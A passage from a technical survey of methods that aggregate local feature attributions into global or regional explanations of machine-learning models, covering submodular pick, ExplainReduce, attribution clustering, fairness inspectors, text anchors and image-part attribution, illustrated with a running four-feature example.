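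LIME gives each feature a global importance score, Iⱼ, and counts each feature only once, so an explanation that only repeats features the user has already seen adds nothing. In a small example with five documents and five words, the method first picks a document that contains the most common word and one other. It then picks a document with two new words, because another document with only the first two would be redundant.

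Finding the best set would take far too long for a large dataset, so the method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage the most. As the set grows, the coverage an explanation would add can shrink but never increase, because features already covered don't count again. This property, known as submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

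Submodular pick depends on explanations that mention only some of the features. LIME's explanations do this because the user limits their length. In the SHAP matrix of the four-feature example, every entry is nonzero, so any row covers all four features and adding a second row wouldn't increase coverage.

Suppose we keep only the largest attribution in each row. A then explains 760 rows and B explains 40, and their importance scores are √760 ≈ 27.6 and √380 ≈ 19.5. The method sensibly picks a row explained by A and then one explained by B. But it ignores signs, so A counts as covered after a single row. The user may see A raise one prediction and never learn that it lowers the output in half of the cases.

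### Tests of submodular pick with users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the selected explanations help people choose between two classifiers that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One classifier used the original posts, and the other used a cleaned version without many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. To find out which was better, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject.

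| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. The participants, recruited online, knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each looked at six posts with explanations of up to six words, then said which classifier would work better in the real world. Each way of choosing and explaining the posts had 100 participants. Most identified the better classifier even when the posts were chosen at random, but submodular pick greatly improved their success rate.

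In another experiment, participants tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to other participants, for three rounds in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. People removed more words with submodular pick, 200 on average compared with 157. The three rounds took less than 11 minutes of a person's time.

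Simulated users gave similar results. The researchers trained pairs of random forests that had almost the same accuracy on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data, partly because of artificial features that were only useful in training. Over 800 runs, submodular pick with LIME was the best way to identify the better forest, and its advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

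These tests show that the method is better than choosing at random, which is a low bar. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with nothing else, and that it is unclear how well the selected cases represent the model's overall behaviour. Another weakness is that the importance score, which determines which explanations the user sees, favours common words. Comparing submodular pick with a simple list of the most important words would also be useful, because the list might have revealed "Posting" just as quickly.

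### Keeping a few local models

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, choose explanations by how well they predict the black box's outputs. This requires local explanations that can make predictions, such as LIME's linear models with their coefficients and intercepts, so a table of attributions is not enough by itself.

The method applies each of a few hundred local models to every case, not just the case it was made for, and records the errors in a table with one row per local model and one column per case. If a model made for one patient also predicts the output for 200 others, most of the explanations for those 200 are redundant.

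For a set S of local models, the method calculates two quantities:

- Coverage is the share of cases for which at least one model in S has an error of at most ε, a tolerance set by the user.
- Loss is the average error when the best model in S handles each case.

The user can maximise coverage, minimise loss or balance the two:

utility(S) = λ × coverage(S) + (1 − λ) × [loss₀ − loss(S)] / loss₀

Here loss₀ is the loss of a simple baseline, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Seppäläinen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that the results were not very sensitive to this choice. As in submodular pick, a greedy search adds one explanation at a time and is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible utility. In tests that selected 5 out of 100 explanations, greedy coverage was 97% to 99% of the maximum.

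The four-feature example shows how a few local models can be enough. Suppose each local model gives the correct output for its own case and after any change to a single feature. For cases with C = D = 1, the local model is 2A + 10B + 2C + 2D − 3. It is also correct when C and D differ, so it reproduces 600 of the 800 rows exactly, but it is too low by 4 when C and D are both 0.

The local model for C = D = 0 is 2A + 10B − 2C − 2D + 1, which is correct for all of the remaining rows, so the two models together cover 100% of the data. The coefficients of A and B are the same in both models, but those of C and D change sign, which clearly indicates an interaction.

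### Results for about five models

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets with several kinds of local explanation, including LIME and SHAP. For most datasets, about five local models predicted the black box's outputs on new cases as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little improvement. Greedy selections had lower errors than random ones.

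In one dataset of simulated proton collisions, a random forest classified particle jets by whether a quark or a gluon had produced them. ExplainReduce reduced 500 explanations to four linear models, which agreed with physical theory. For example, wide jets are more typical of gluons, and the linear model for the most clear-cut cases had high weights on the measures of width.

The ExplainReduce paper also compares its method with submodular pick, GLocalX and an earlier method that searches for an optimal set of explanations. ExplainReduce had equal or better fidelity on nearly all the datasets. It and submodular pick took a few seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands. The comparison somewhat favours ExplainReduce, since submodular pick does not try to minimise prediction errors.

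On the Adult census data, a much simpler baseline, a single linear model fitted to all cases, had a lower average error on new cases than even the full set of local models. However, it was accurate to within the tolerance for only about 60% of the cases, fewer than the local models covered.

The four-feature example shows how this can happen. The best single linear model, 2A + 10B, is wrong by 1 in every row, so its mean squared error is 1. The two local models have no error if each case goes to the right one. But if we assign cases at random, half of the 400 rows in which C and D are equal would go to the wrong model and be off by 4, giving a mean squared error of 4.

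A reader may have five clear formulas and still not know which one to use for a new case. Coverage does not reflect this problem because it uses the best model for each case, and finding that model requires the black box's output. For a new case, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar case in the original data and use the local model assigned to it. They consider the lack of attention to where each model applies to be the main limitation of their method. *GLEAMS* (2024) avoids the problem by dividing the input space into boxes and fitting a linear model in each, but it has to query the black box instead of reusing existing explanations.

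### Fidelity, coverage and readability

The word "coverage" has a different meaning for each method, so the figures are not comparable across papers.

| Method | What the user reads | What it covers | Evidence of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation tree | One small tree | Every case, in exactly one leaf | Not measured |
| Matrix factorisation | A few rules per class | Cases that match a rule, with possible gaps and overlaps | F1 of 0.72 to 0.94 on three small datasets |
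| Submodular pick | A few explained predictions | Important features, not cases | Not applicable, as the explanations describe only their own cases |
| ExplainReduce | About five local models | Cases predicted to within a tolerance | Similar to 500 local models on most of 12 datasets |

ExplainReduce has the strongest evidence of fidelity, but its output can be the hardest to read. One of its datasets, on spam, has 57 features, so a summary of five linear models could have 285 coefficients. Rules are easier to check against what an expert already knows, as the phone network guideline showed, but they describe smooth or diagonal boundaries poorly. Only Ribeiro and colleagues tested their summaries on users. Their experiments measured whether people could choose or improve a classifier, not whether they could predict what it would do.

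Analysts can test any summary that makes predictions by comparing it with the model on new cases, with a single linear model as a useful baseline. They should also look at which cases the summary gets wrong. In the four-feature example, a summary could match the model perfectly on every case with B = 0, which is 95% of the data, and be useless for the rest.

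## How can one find groups of cases that the model treats differently?

The 40 cases with B = 1 are easy to find in the four-feature example because we wrote the model. With a real model, analysts can look for such groups by clustering the rows of the attribution matrix. Each cluster contains cases whose predictions have similar explanations.

### Clustering explanations instead of inputs

Clustering usually groups cases by their input features. A hospital might group patients by age, weight and cholesterol to look for subtypes of a disease. Lundberg and colleagues point out two problems with this. First, the distance between two patients depends on how differences in weight are scaled against differences in age, and rescaling the features does not guarantee that they become comparable. Second, the clustering doesn't take into account which features matter for the outcome, so it produces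 the same groups for a study of kidney disease as for a study of diabetes.

Clustering the attributions avoids both problems. Every column is in the units of the model's output, so a difference of 0.5 means the same thing in each. With interventional SHAP, though not always with observational SHAP, a feature the model doesn't use has a column of zeros and can't affect the distances. Because SHAP values add up to the output minus the mean, two cases with the same attributions have the same output.

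In the four-feature example, C and D each have an attribution of 0.5 when they are equal and −0.5 when they differ. Cases with C = D = 0 and cases with C = D = 1 therefore have the same values for C and D in the attribution matrix. An algorithm that groups cases by their inputs would be more likely to put C = D = 1 with C = 1, D = 0, because those inputs differ in only one of the two features, while C = D = 0 and C = D = 1 differ in both.

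We can cluster the 800 rows of SHAP values with k-means, which looks for the groups that minimize the squared distances between rows and their group's average. With two groups, it separates the 40 rows with B = 1 from the rest. With three, it also splits the rest by A. With five, it splits both of those larger groups by whether C equals D, a distinction the interpretation tree never found.

Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality data in a similar way, using an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The broadest division was by age, into young, middle-aged and older people. These groups contained smaller ones, such as people who had developed high blood pressure early, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people. All three are known to have a high risk of death, and ordinary clustering of the inputs did not find them. However,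 the researchers identified these groups by inspecting a heatmap and did not report whether the same groups would appear in a new sample.

### Global Attribution Mapping

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a summary with one explanation per group. They call the method Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), and it has four steps:

1. Take the absolute values of the attributions in each row and divide them by their total, so that each feature has a share and the shares add up to 1.
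2. Rank the features in each row by their shares, and calculate a distance between every pair of rows that reflects how much their rankings differ.
3. Cluster the rows with K-medoids. This algorithm picks K rows at random as the centres, or medoids, and assigns every other row to the nearest one. In each group, it then makes the row with the smallest total distance to the others the new medoid, and it repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.
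4. Report each medoid as the explanation for its group, along with the group's share of the data.

K-medoids works with any distance, whereas k-means has to average the rows. Each medoid is also the explanation of a real prediction, so an analyst can look up the case it came from.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two distances. The first is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which looks for pairs of features that the two rows rank in opposite orders:

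distance = Σ wᵢwⱼ, summing over the pairs i, j in opposite orders, with wᵢ = pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are feature i's shares in the two rows. The second is a weighted version of Spearman's rho, which compares the rank of each feature in one row with its rank in the other:

distance = Σ pᵢqᵢ (rank of i in the first row − rank of i in the second row)²

Spearman's version is faster when there are many features, and it makes the differences between rows more pronounced.

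GAM drops the signs in its first step, so in the four-feature example it can't distinguish rows where C equals D from rows where they differ. In every row with B = 0, A has a share of 40% and the other features have 20% each. In every row with B = 1, B has a share of 83%. GAM would therefore find two groups, one led by A with 95% of the cases and one led by B with 5%. This is a good summary of which features matter for which cases, but it does not show that A lowers the output for half of the first group.

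Both distances can also be larger for two nearly identical rows than for two very different ones. If a model's two features have shares of 93% and 7% in one row and 5% and 95% in another, the Kendall distance is 0.003. If the shares are 51% and 49% in one row and 49% and 51% in the other, the distance is 0.062, about 20 times as large. This happens because the formula multiplies each feature's shares in the two rows, and the product is small when a feature matters in only one of them. Rows that rank the features in the same order always have a distance of zero, even if the shares are 51% and 49% in one and 99% and 1% in the other.

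### Tests of Global Attribution Mapping

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested GAM on artificial data with two features. In half of the cases only the first feature predicted the class, and in the other half only the second did. They trained a small neural network to 99% accuracy and used LIME to explain its predictions for 2,000 test cases. GAM found a group of 953 cases in which the first feature had a share of 93%, and a group of 1,047 in which the second had a share of 95%. When the first feature predicted the class in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% of the cases in that feature's group.

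The result was much worse with integrated gradients, an attribution method that compares each input with a neutral reference input, or baseline. The groups contained 610 and 1,390 cases instead of about 1,000 each, and their sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. A group's share of the data is therefore unreliable if the attributions are unreliable.

GAM divided 1,000 predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous into three groups, but the groups were nearly the same. Odor ranked first in all of them, with a share of 27% to 29% under the two gradient-based attribution methods. With one of these methods, the main difference among the top features was that stalk root ranked slightly higher for 15% of the mushrooms. Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise that the top features were consistent across three attribution methods, which supports the ranking. But the results also suggest that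 one list of features would have described this model almost as well as three.

They also ran two user studies based on applications for home equity credit. In the first, 55 people recruited online saw a GAM chart and had to remove the three least important of ten unnamed features. In 94% of cases they chose the three that were random noise, though this only required reading a bar chart. In the second, 55 credit modelling practitioners compared GAM with explanations chosen by submodular pick. About equal numbers preferred GAM, preferred submodular pick, or had no preference. Neither study tested whether knowing about the groups helps people understand a model.

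### How many groups are there?

K-medoids and k-means return as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing the number with the silhouette score, which is the average over all rows of:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is a row's average distance to the other rows in its own group, and b is its average distance to the rows in the nearest other group. A score close to 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. For a model that identifies three species of iris, the score was 0.65 with two groups, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. The three groups matched the predicted species, with one exception.

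A model's cases may not form groups even when the average silhouette score is moderately high. Suppose a model has a single feature whose attributions are spread evenly between −1 and +1, so there are no groups. If we cut the range in half, the average silhouette score is still 0.63, using ordinary distances. The halves have average attributions of −0.5 and +0.5 and could easily be mistaken for two types of case, although cases just on either side of the cut have almost identical attributions.

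The kidney model shows that this can matter in practice. Lundberg and colleagues analyzed its attributions with principal component analysis rather than clustering. This method finds the directions in which the rows vary most, and they plotted each patient visit along the top two. One direction followed creatinine in the blood, a sign of how well the kidneys filter, and the other followed protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Predicted risk rose roughly continuously across the plot. A clustering algorithm would have divided these visits into "types" of kidney patient that the model does not distinguish.

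Plotting the attributions before clustering them helps show whether they form separate groups. So does comparing the silhouette score with the score for artificial data that have a similar spread but no groups. Repeating the clustering on different samples also helps, because boundaries drawn through a continuous cloud tend to move from one sample to the next.

### Groups that occupy one region of the inputs

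Cases with similar attributions may not respond to changes in the same way. In the four-feature example, cases with C = D = 1 and cases with C = D = 0 belong to the same group, but the output falls when D is lowered to 0 in the first kind of case and when D is raised to 1 in the second. Such a group is also hard to describe to someone who sees only the inputs.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, therefore require each group, which they call a cohort, to occupy its own region of the input space. Every cohort has a centre, and each case belongs to the cohort with the nearest centre. The method chooses the centres to minimise:

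(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x) − e(x)‖² + λ √( max( (k − k*)/n, 0 ) )

The first part is the average squared distance between a case's attributions, φ(x), and the average attributions of its cohort, e(x). The second part is a penalty for having more cohorts than the user wants. There are n cases and k cohorts, k* is the desired number of cohorts, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

CohEx also recalculates the attributions within each cohort. SHAP values normally depend on background data from the whole population, so a change in how the model treats older patients can alter the explanations for younger ones. To prevent this, CohEx uses only the cohort's own members as background data. But new attributions can call for different cohorts, so the method has to go back and forth:

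1. Pick k cases at random as centres and assign every case to the nearest one.
2. Recalculate the attributions in each cohort, using only its members.
3. Search for better centres by adding and removing them one at a time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, then start again from other random centres and keep the best result.

Recalculating the attributions changes what they explain. If the cases with B = 1 form a cohort in the four-feature example, B's attribution falls from 9.5 to 0 because B no longer varies. The new attributions explain why outputs differ within the cohort but no longer show why they are so much higher than those of other cases, so a reader also needs each cohort's average output.

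Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three alternatives on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. VINE clusters the attributions alone, REPID divides the inputs with a decision tree, and the third is CohEx without the recalculation.

| Method | Variation within groups | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
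| CohEx without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

For the third column, the researchers randomised some of the model's outputs outside a group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. CohEx did best on this measure and on variation within groups. Part of its advantage on within-group variation may come from the recalculation itself, since attributions tend to be smaller when background cases are similar to the case being explained.

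CohEx's main weakness, shown in the last column, is that two runs on the same data can produce quite different cohorts. The column gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Anyone who plans to name the cohorts or act on them should check that they reappear in repeated runs.

In an artificial example, a decision tree used patients' age and family history to predict a disease. CohEx was the only method that found a region where family history mattered more than age. The original attributions were larger for age in nearly every patient, so methods that kept those attributions could not have found this region.

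### Regions where features don't interact

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, look for regions where the model is close to additive, meaning that each feature has its own effect, without interactions. They do this because explanation methods often disagree about the same model, and they prove that interactions cause the disagreement among three common methods.

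In the four-feature example, the importance of feature C is 0 when measured by the variance of its partial dependence plot, 0.25 by its mean squared SHAP value, and 1 by a version of permutation importance that measures changes in the output. The first method leaves out C's interaction with D, the second gives C half of it, and the third gives C all of it. All three methods give 1 for A, which doesn't interact with any other feature.

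To find better regions, Laberge and colleagues grow a decision tree that they call an FD-Tree (FD stands for functional decomposition). One of its possible objectives is the average squared error from leaving out all interactions:

cost = average of [ f(x) − f₀ − Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) ]²

Here f₀ is the mean output in the region, and fⱼ is the partial dependence of feature j in that region, minus f₀. At each step, the algorithm chooses the split with the lowest total cost.

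Over the whole four-feature dataset, the cost is 1, the variance of the interaction term. Splitting on A or B leaves it at 1, but splitting on C or D reduces it to 0. If the tree splits on C, the model in each region is a simple sum:

- C = 0: f = 2A + 10B − 2D + 1
- C = 1: f = 2A + 10B + 2D − 1

The algorithm is greedy, like the one for the interpretation tree. With the three-way interaction among C, D and G, the cost is still 1 after any single split, so the algorithm can't use it to pick the right one. Laberge and colleagues also tried another objective, the disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance. It works better here because it falls from 3 to 2 after a split on C, D or G but stays at 3 after a split on A or B.

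The researchers grew 540 trees for 60 models (random forests and boosted trees) trained on six datasets. Explanations shrink when the background data come from a small region, and this alone reduces the disagreement between them, so even random splits appeared to help. But FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more than random trees did. They also did better than ordinary decision trees fitted to the models' outputs, which shrank the explanations the most.

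On the Adult census data, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being young lowered the predicted chance of a high income in both groups, but more for married people. Being old lowered it for married people and raised it for unmarried people. A single plot for the whole population mixed these patterns.

On the bike data, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth and partial dependence gave it no importance. All the trees split on "working day" first. The hour of the day had its largest effects at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

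FD-Tree users have to read a separate ranking or set of plots for every region, which Laberge and colleagues accept in order to get a faithful explanation. Interactions are only one reason methods disagree, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to disagreements that come from dependence between features.

### Are SHAP values the right thing to cluster?

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that SHAP values and LIME can fail to identify the features that matter for a case, even if the features are independent and the calculations are exact. One of their examples is a model that outputs X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or less, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. For a case with X₆ = −1, the model outputs X₁ + X₂, but SHAP usually gives X₃ and X₄ some credit too, because it also averages over situations in which X₆ is unknown and could be positive. This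 is reasonable for explaining how the case differs from the average, but unhelpful for grouping cases by the part of the model that applies to them.

Their method, R-LOCO, clusters a different matrix. It applies leave-one-feature-out to each case separately:

Δⱼ(x, y) = ℓ(f₋ⱼ(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f₋ⱼ is a model trained without feature j, and ℓ is the loss. R-LOCO clusters the rows of these values and uses each cluster's average as the explanation for its members.

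Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models that use different formulas in different regions. The table shows what share of the active formula's features each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| R-LOCO, given the correct groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
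| One ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Clustering by importance did better than clustering by inputs on all three models, but only slightly on the last. The results with the correct groups show that most of the remaining errors came from the clustering. However, these models suit R-LOCO, since they consist of separate regions with different active features.

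In a test on real diabetes data, the researchers set the most important features to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. R-LOCO identified these features best, followed by FD-Trees. Clustering the SHAP values and averaging them within groups was no better than using each case's own SHAP values.

R-LOCO has the same weakness as GAM if the loss is the squared error. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative. Squaring removes the sign, so cases from the two regions can have identical rows. In the four-feature example, C and D would both have a value of 1 in every row. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the output, which is +1 when C equals D and −1 when they differ.

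### Can the attributions reveal a protected attribute?

Sometimes the groups are known in advance, and an auditor might check whether the model treats men and women, or two ethnic groups, differently. The usual test is demographic parity, which requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution in each group.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter standard called equal treatment, which requires the whole row of attributions to have the same distribution in each group. A model that meets this standard also satisfies demographic parity, because its output is the sum of the attributions plus a constant. But a model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment, because group differences in separate attributions can cancel out in the sum.

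The four-feature example contains such a case. Suppose everyone in one group has A = 0, B = 0 and C equal to D, and everyone in another has A = 1, B = 0 and C different from D. The model outputs 1 for everyone in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But A lowers the output for the first group and raises it for the second, while C and D do the opposite.

The test uses a second model, the inspector, which tries to predict a person's group from their attributions:

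1. Train the model on one third of the data.
2. Calculate attributions for another third, leaving out the protected attribute, and train the inspector on them.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the last third. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a statistical test shows that the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, the model fails the equal-treatment standard. In the example above, the AUC would be 1.

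The attribution of the protected attribute itself can fail to reveal a difference between groups, because a model can ignore the attribute and rely on a proxy. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) suggests using this attribution to check demographic parity, with a mean absolute SHAP value well above zero as the sign of a violation. But in the version of the example with E, the unused copy of A, E's interventional SHAP value is always zero, even though the average output is 2 higher when E = 1.

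Mougan and colleagues tested the inspector on artificial data in which one of three features was correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on that feature, the AUC rose with the correlation. When it didn't, the AUC stayed near 0.5, while an inspector trained on the inputs gave a false positive. They also compared pairs of racial groups in US income data, using boosted trees as the model. The inspector had a higher AUC when trained on attributions than on outputs alone, and education contributed strongly to the difference between groups.

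In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) takes an inspector's better-than-chance performance as proof that the model treats the groups differently. Whether that follows depends on what "treats" means, because a model can apply the same formula to everyone and still fail the test if the groups differ in a feature it uses. If one group has more education on average, any model that gives higher scores for education will probably fail. The test can't determine whether that is unfair, since education could be a legitimate requirement for a job or a proxy for race. The thesis also includes a test of whether group membership still matters in rankings after accounting for legitimate features.

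An AUC near 0.5 does not prove equal treatment either. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector. It takes a weighted sum of the attributions, so it can miss patterns that depend on combinations of them. Suppose that when B = 0, one group has A = 1 if C equals D and A = 0 if they differ, and the other group has the reverse. If both kinds of case are equally common in each group, every attribution has the same average in both groups, and logistic regression gets an AUC of 0.5. But the model outputs 3 or −1 for the first group and always 1 for the second. A decision tree that splits on two attributions would separate the groups perfectly, so an auditor should try more than one kind of inspector before concluding that the model treats the groups equally.

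## How are attributions combined when the inputs are images or text?

A column of the attribution matrix is only worth summarising if it means the same thing in every row. In a table of patients, one column might hold each patient's blood pressure. In a set of photographs, pixel 500 could be part of a dog in one image and part of the sky in the next, so its average attribution describes neither. Text has the same problem if the columns are word positions, because the fifth word differs between sentences.

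Suppose the attributions of A, B, C and D in the four-feature example appeared in a random order in each row, as objects do in photographs. Every column would have a mean absolute attribution of about 0.74, the average of 1.00, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50. Each row would still correctly explain its prediction, but the column means would no longer rank the features.

### Words as columns

The usual solution for text is to use one column per vocabulary word, regardless of where the word appears. As with LIME's word scores, summing the attributions then favours common words, while averaging them over occurrences favours rare ones, because a word that appears only once and happens to matter there can get the highest possible average.

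A column also merges a word's different senses. "Like" can express approval ("I like it") or a comparison ("like this"). If a word raises the output in one sense and lowers it in another, the signed attributions cancel, as they do for C in the four-feature example. Absolute values don't show which sense mattered, so an analyst still has to read some of the sentences.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, looked for a score that favours neither common nor rare words. Their local explanations come from Anchors, which here labels each word as an anchor or not instead of giving it a signed number. To test a word, Anchors keeps it and replaces other words at random with suggestions from a language model. If the classifier's prediction stays the same often enough, the word is an anchor.

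Some anchors are mistakes, and common words collect more of them. Mor and colleagues therefore assume that an anchor is genuine with probability α. Genuine anchors follow one distribution of words, q, and mistaken ones follow the same distribution as the non-anchors, p. A word's expected share of all anchors is then αq + (1 − α)p, and solving for q gives the score:

q(w) = (1/α) × (w's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (w's share of all non-anchors)

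They set α to 0.5, which makes the score twice the first share minus the second. Here is an invented example in which the documents of one class contain 1,000 anchors and 20,000 non-anchors:

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Average over occurrences | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 1,970 | 1.5% | −3.85% |
| broke | 20 | 10 | 67% | 3.95% |
| tipping | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.20% |

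The count ranks "the" first, the average ranks "tipping" first, and the new score ranks "broke" first. A probability can't be negative, so a final smoothing step makes all the scores positive without changing their order.

The real lists followed the same pattern. For toy reviews that were not spam, the average ranked words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" highly, while the count ranked "it", "the" and "to" highly. The new score ranked "disappointment", "broke" and "waste" highly, although "not", "but" and "it" were still in its top ten.

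### Making Anchors faster

Anchors has to run the classifier many times for every word of every document. On 10,000 documents, the released code took Mor and colleagues almost two days, and more efficient code still took over an hour. They reduced the time further with several shortcuts:

- Update a list of the top 20 words after each document, so that users can see early results.
- Skip a word if it couldn't reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. This saves 30% to 40% of the running time.
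- Choose replacement words from 50 suggestions instead of 500.
- Accept less certainty about each anchor, and use a lower threshold for words that have often been anchors before.
- Ignore function words such as "the", and words that occur fewer than five times.

These changes made the calculation up to 30 times faster, usually with a small loss of quality. About 80% of the top words stayed the same. Being less certain about each anchor does little harm because many of the errors average out over the collection.

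To compare the scores, Mor and colleagues deleted each class's top 20 words from short tweets and product reviews and measured how far the probability of that class fell. The average over occurrences did worst, and the simple count did about as well as the new score. Van der Linden and colleagues had found that the average did clearly better than LIME's total, but their test deleted words from every document. In the newer test, a document that contains none of the 20 words stays unchanged, so finding rare words barely improves a score's result.

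A second test gives stronger evidence that the classifiers react to the words on the list. The researchers added a short sentence to every document with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" reduced accuracy by 60%, but only by 8% when "usual" replaced "small". Adding "People should support others more" reduced it by 62%, but only by 1% when "back" replaced "support". The researchers wrote the sentences and chose the substitutes by hand, so other sentences might have had less effect.

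### Named parts of images

For images, analysts can replace pixels with named parts such as "eyes" or "mane". Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka's tree for a scene-recognition model also needed features that keep their meaning from one image to the next. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, build what they call Segment Attribution Tables:

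1. Make a heatmap that gives every pixel an attribution.
2. Use a segmentation model to outline and name parts of the image. The outlines can overlap.
3. Average the attributions within each part, then drop the sign.
4. Rank the parts within each image.
5. Average the values or the ranks over all images.

The formula for step 3 is:

aᵢ = | (1/Zᵢ) Σ A(x, y) |, summing over the Zᵢ pixels in part i

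A(x, y) is the attribution of the pixel at position (x, y). The method works with any kind of heatmap. With LIME or SHAP, it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

Positive and negative pixel attributions within a part cancel because they are averaged before the sign is removed. Dividing by the number of pixels also favours small parts. In one experiment, a watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel and a horse's or zebra's mane averaged 0.0051. If the watermark covered 1,000 pixels and the mane 5,000, the mane would rank first by total attribution, with 25.5 against the watermark's 13.5.

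Step 5 involves the same choice for image parts as for words. "Relative" aggregation averages over only the images in which the segmentation model found the part, while "absolute" aggregation counts a missing part as zero. A rare but influential part can therefore rank high under relative aggregation and low under absolute aggregation.

Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra images. They varied the share of zebra training images with a watermark, then explained each network's predictions on test images that all had one. The watermark clearly stood out among the 12 parts once 15% of the zebra training images had one. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3, yet accuracy on marked and unmarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. Clustering the heatmaps directly would probably have split the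 watermark into several groups, one for each corner.

However, "watermark" was one of the 12 parts only because the researchers put it on the list. The experiment shows that the tables can measure a suspected shortcut, which is easier than discovering an unsuspected one. The segmentation model can also generate the list of parts, but that list may omit or mislabel the one that matters.

Another experiment used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing in surroundings typical of each activity. One network was trained on these photographs alone, and another was also trained on some with different surroundings. For all three activities, the second network relied more on the person and generally less on rock, water and sea. Even so, "person" came first in only one of the six rankings.

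Other methods obtain the parts differently. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) matches each image to a similar one with labelled parts, then searches for a short symbolic explanation that covers the model's predictions. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) analyses models that outline structures such as the aorta in 3D images. It adds up the attributions within each labelled region and averages the totals over many images to produce a table of how much each region affects the model's outline of every other region.

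### Concepts inside the network

We can know that a model relies on a bird's head without knowing whether it responds to the colour, the shape or the texture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead divides each prediction among the channels of a hidden layer. A channel is a detector that responds to the same kind of pattern anywhere in the image, so it can serve as a column. These methods need access to the inside of the network, so they do not treat it as a black box.

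Concept relevance propagation starts with the score for a class and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is j's relevance. A channel's attribution is the relevance that reaches it, summed over all positions in the image. To find out what a channel detects, the researchers look at the images in which it had the most relevance, and they found, for example, that one channel detected fur.

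A channel, like a word, can have several meanings. In one network, a channel for thin white strokes helped recognise safes, whistles and can openers because many of the training photographs had a watermark. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, which are legitimate clues. An average over all classes would combine these uses.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, summarise each class with one or more prototypes, which are typical patterns of channel attributions. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the rows of the attribution matrix for that class:

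p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

ν is a row of channel attributions. Each Gaussian N describes a cluster with centre μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, and λᵢ is its share of the class. The centres are the prototypes, and the closest training image illustrates each one. For a new prediction, the difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, it relied more on water and less on the colour red.

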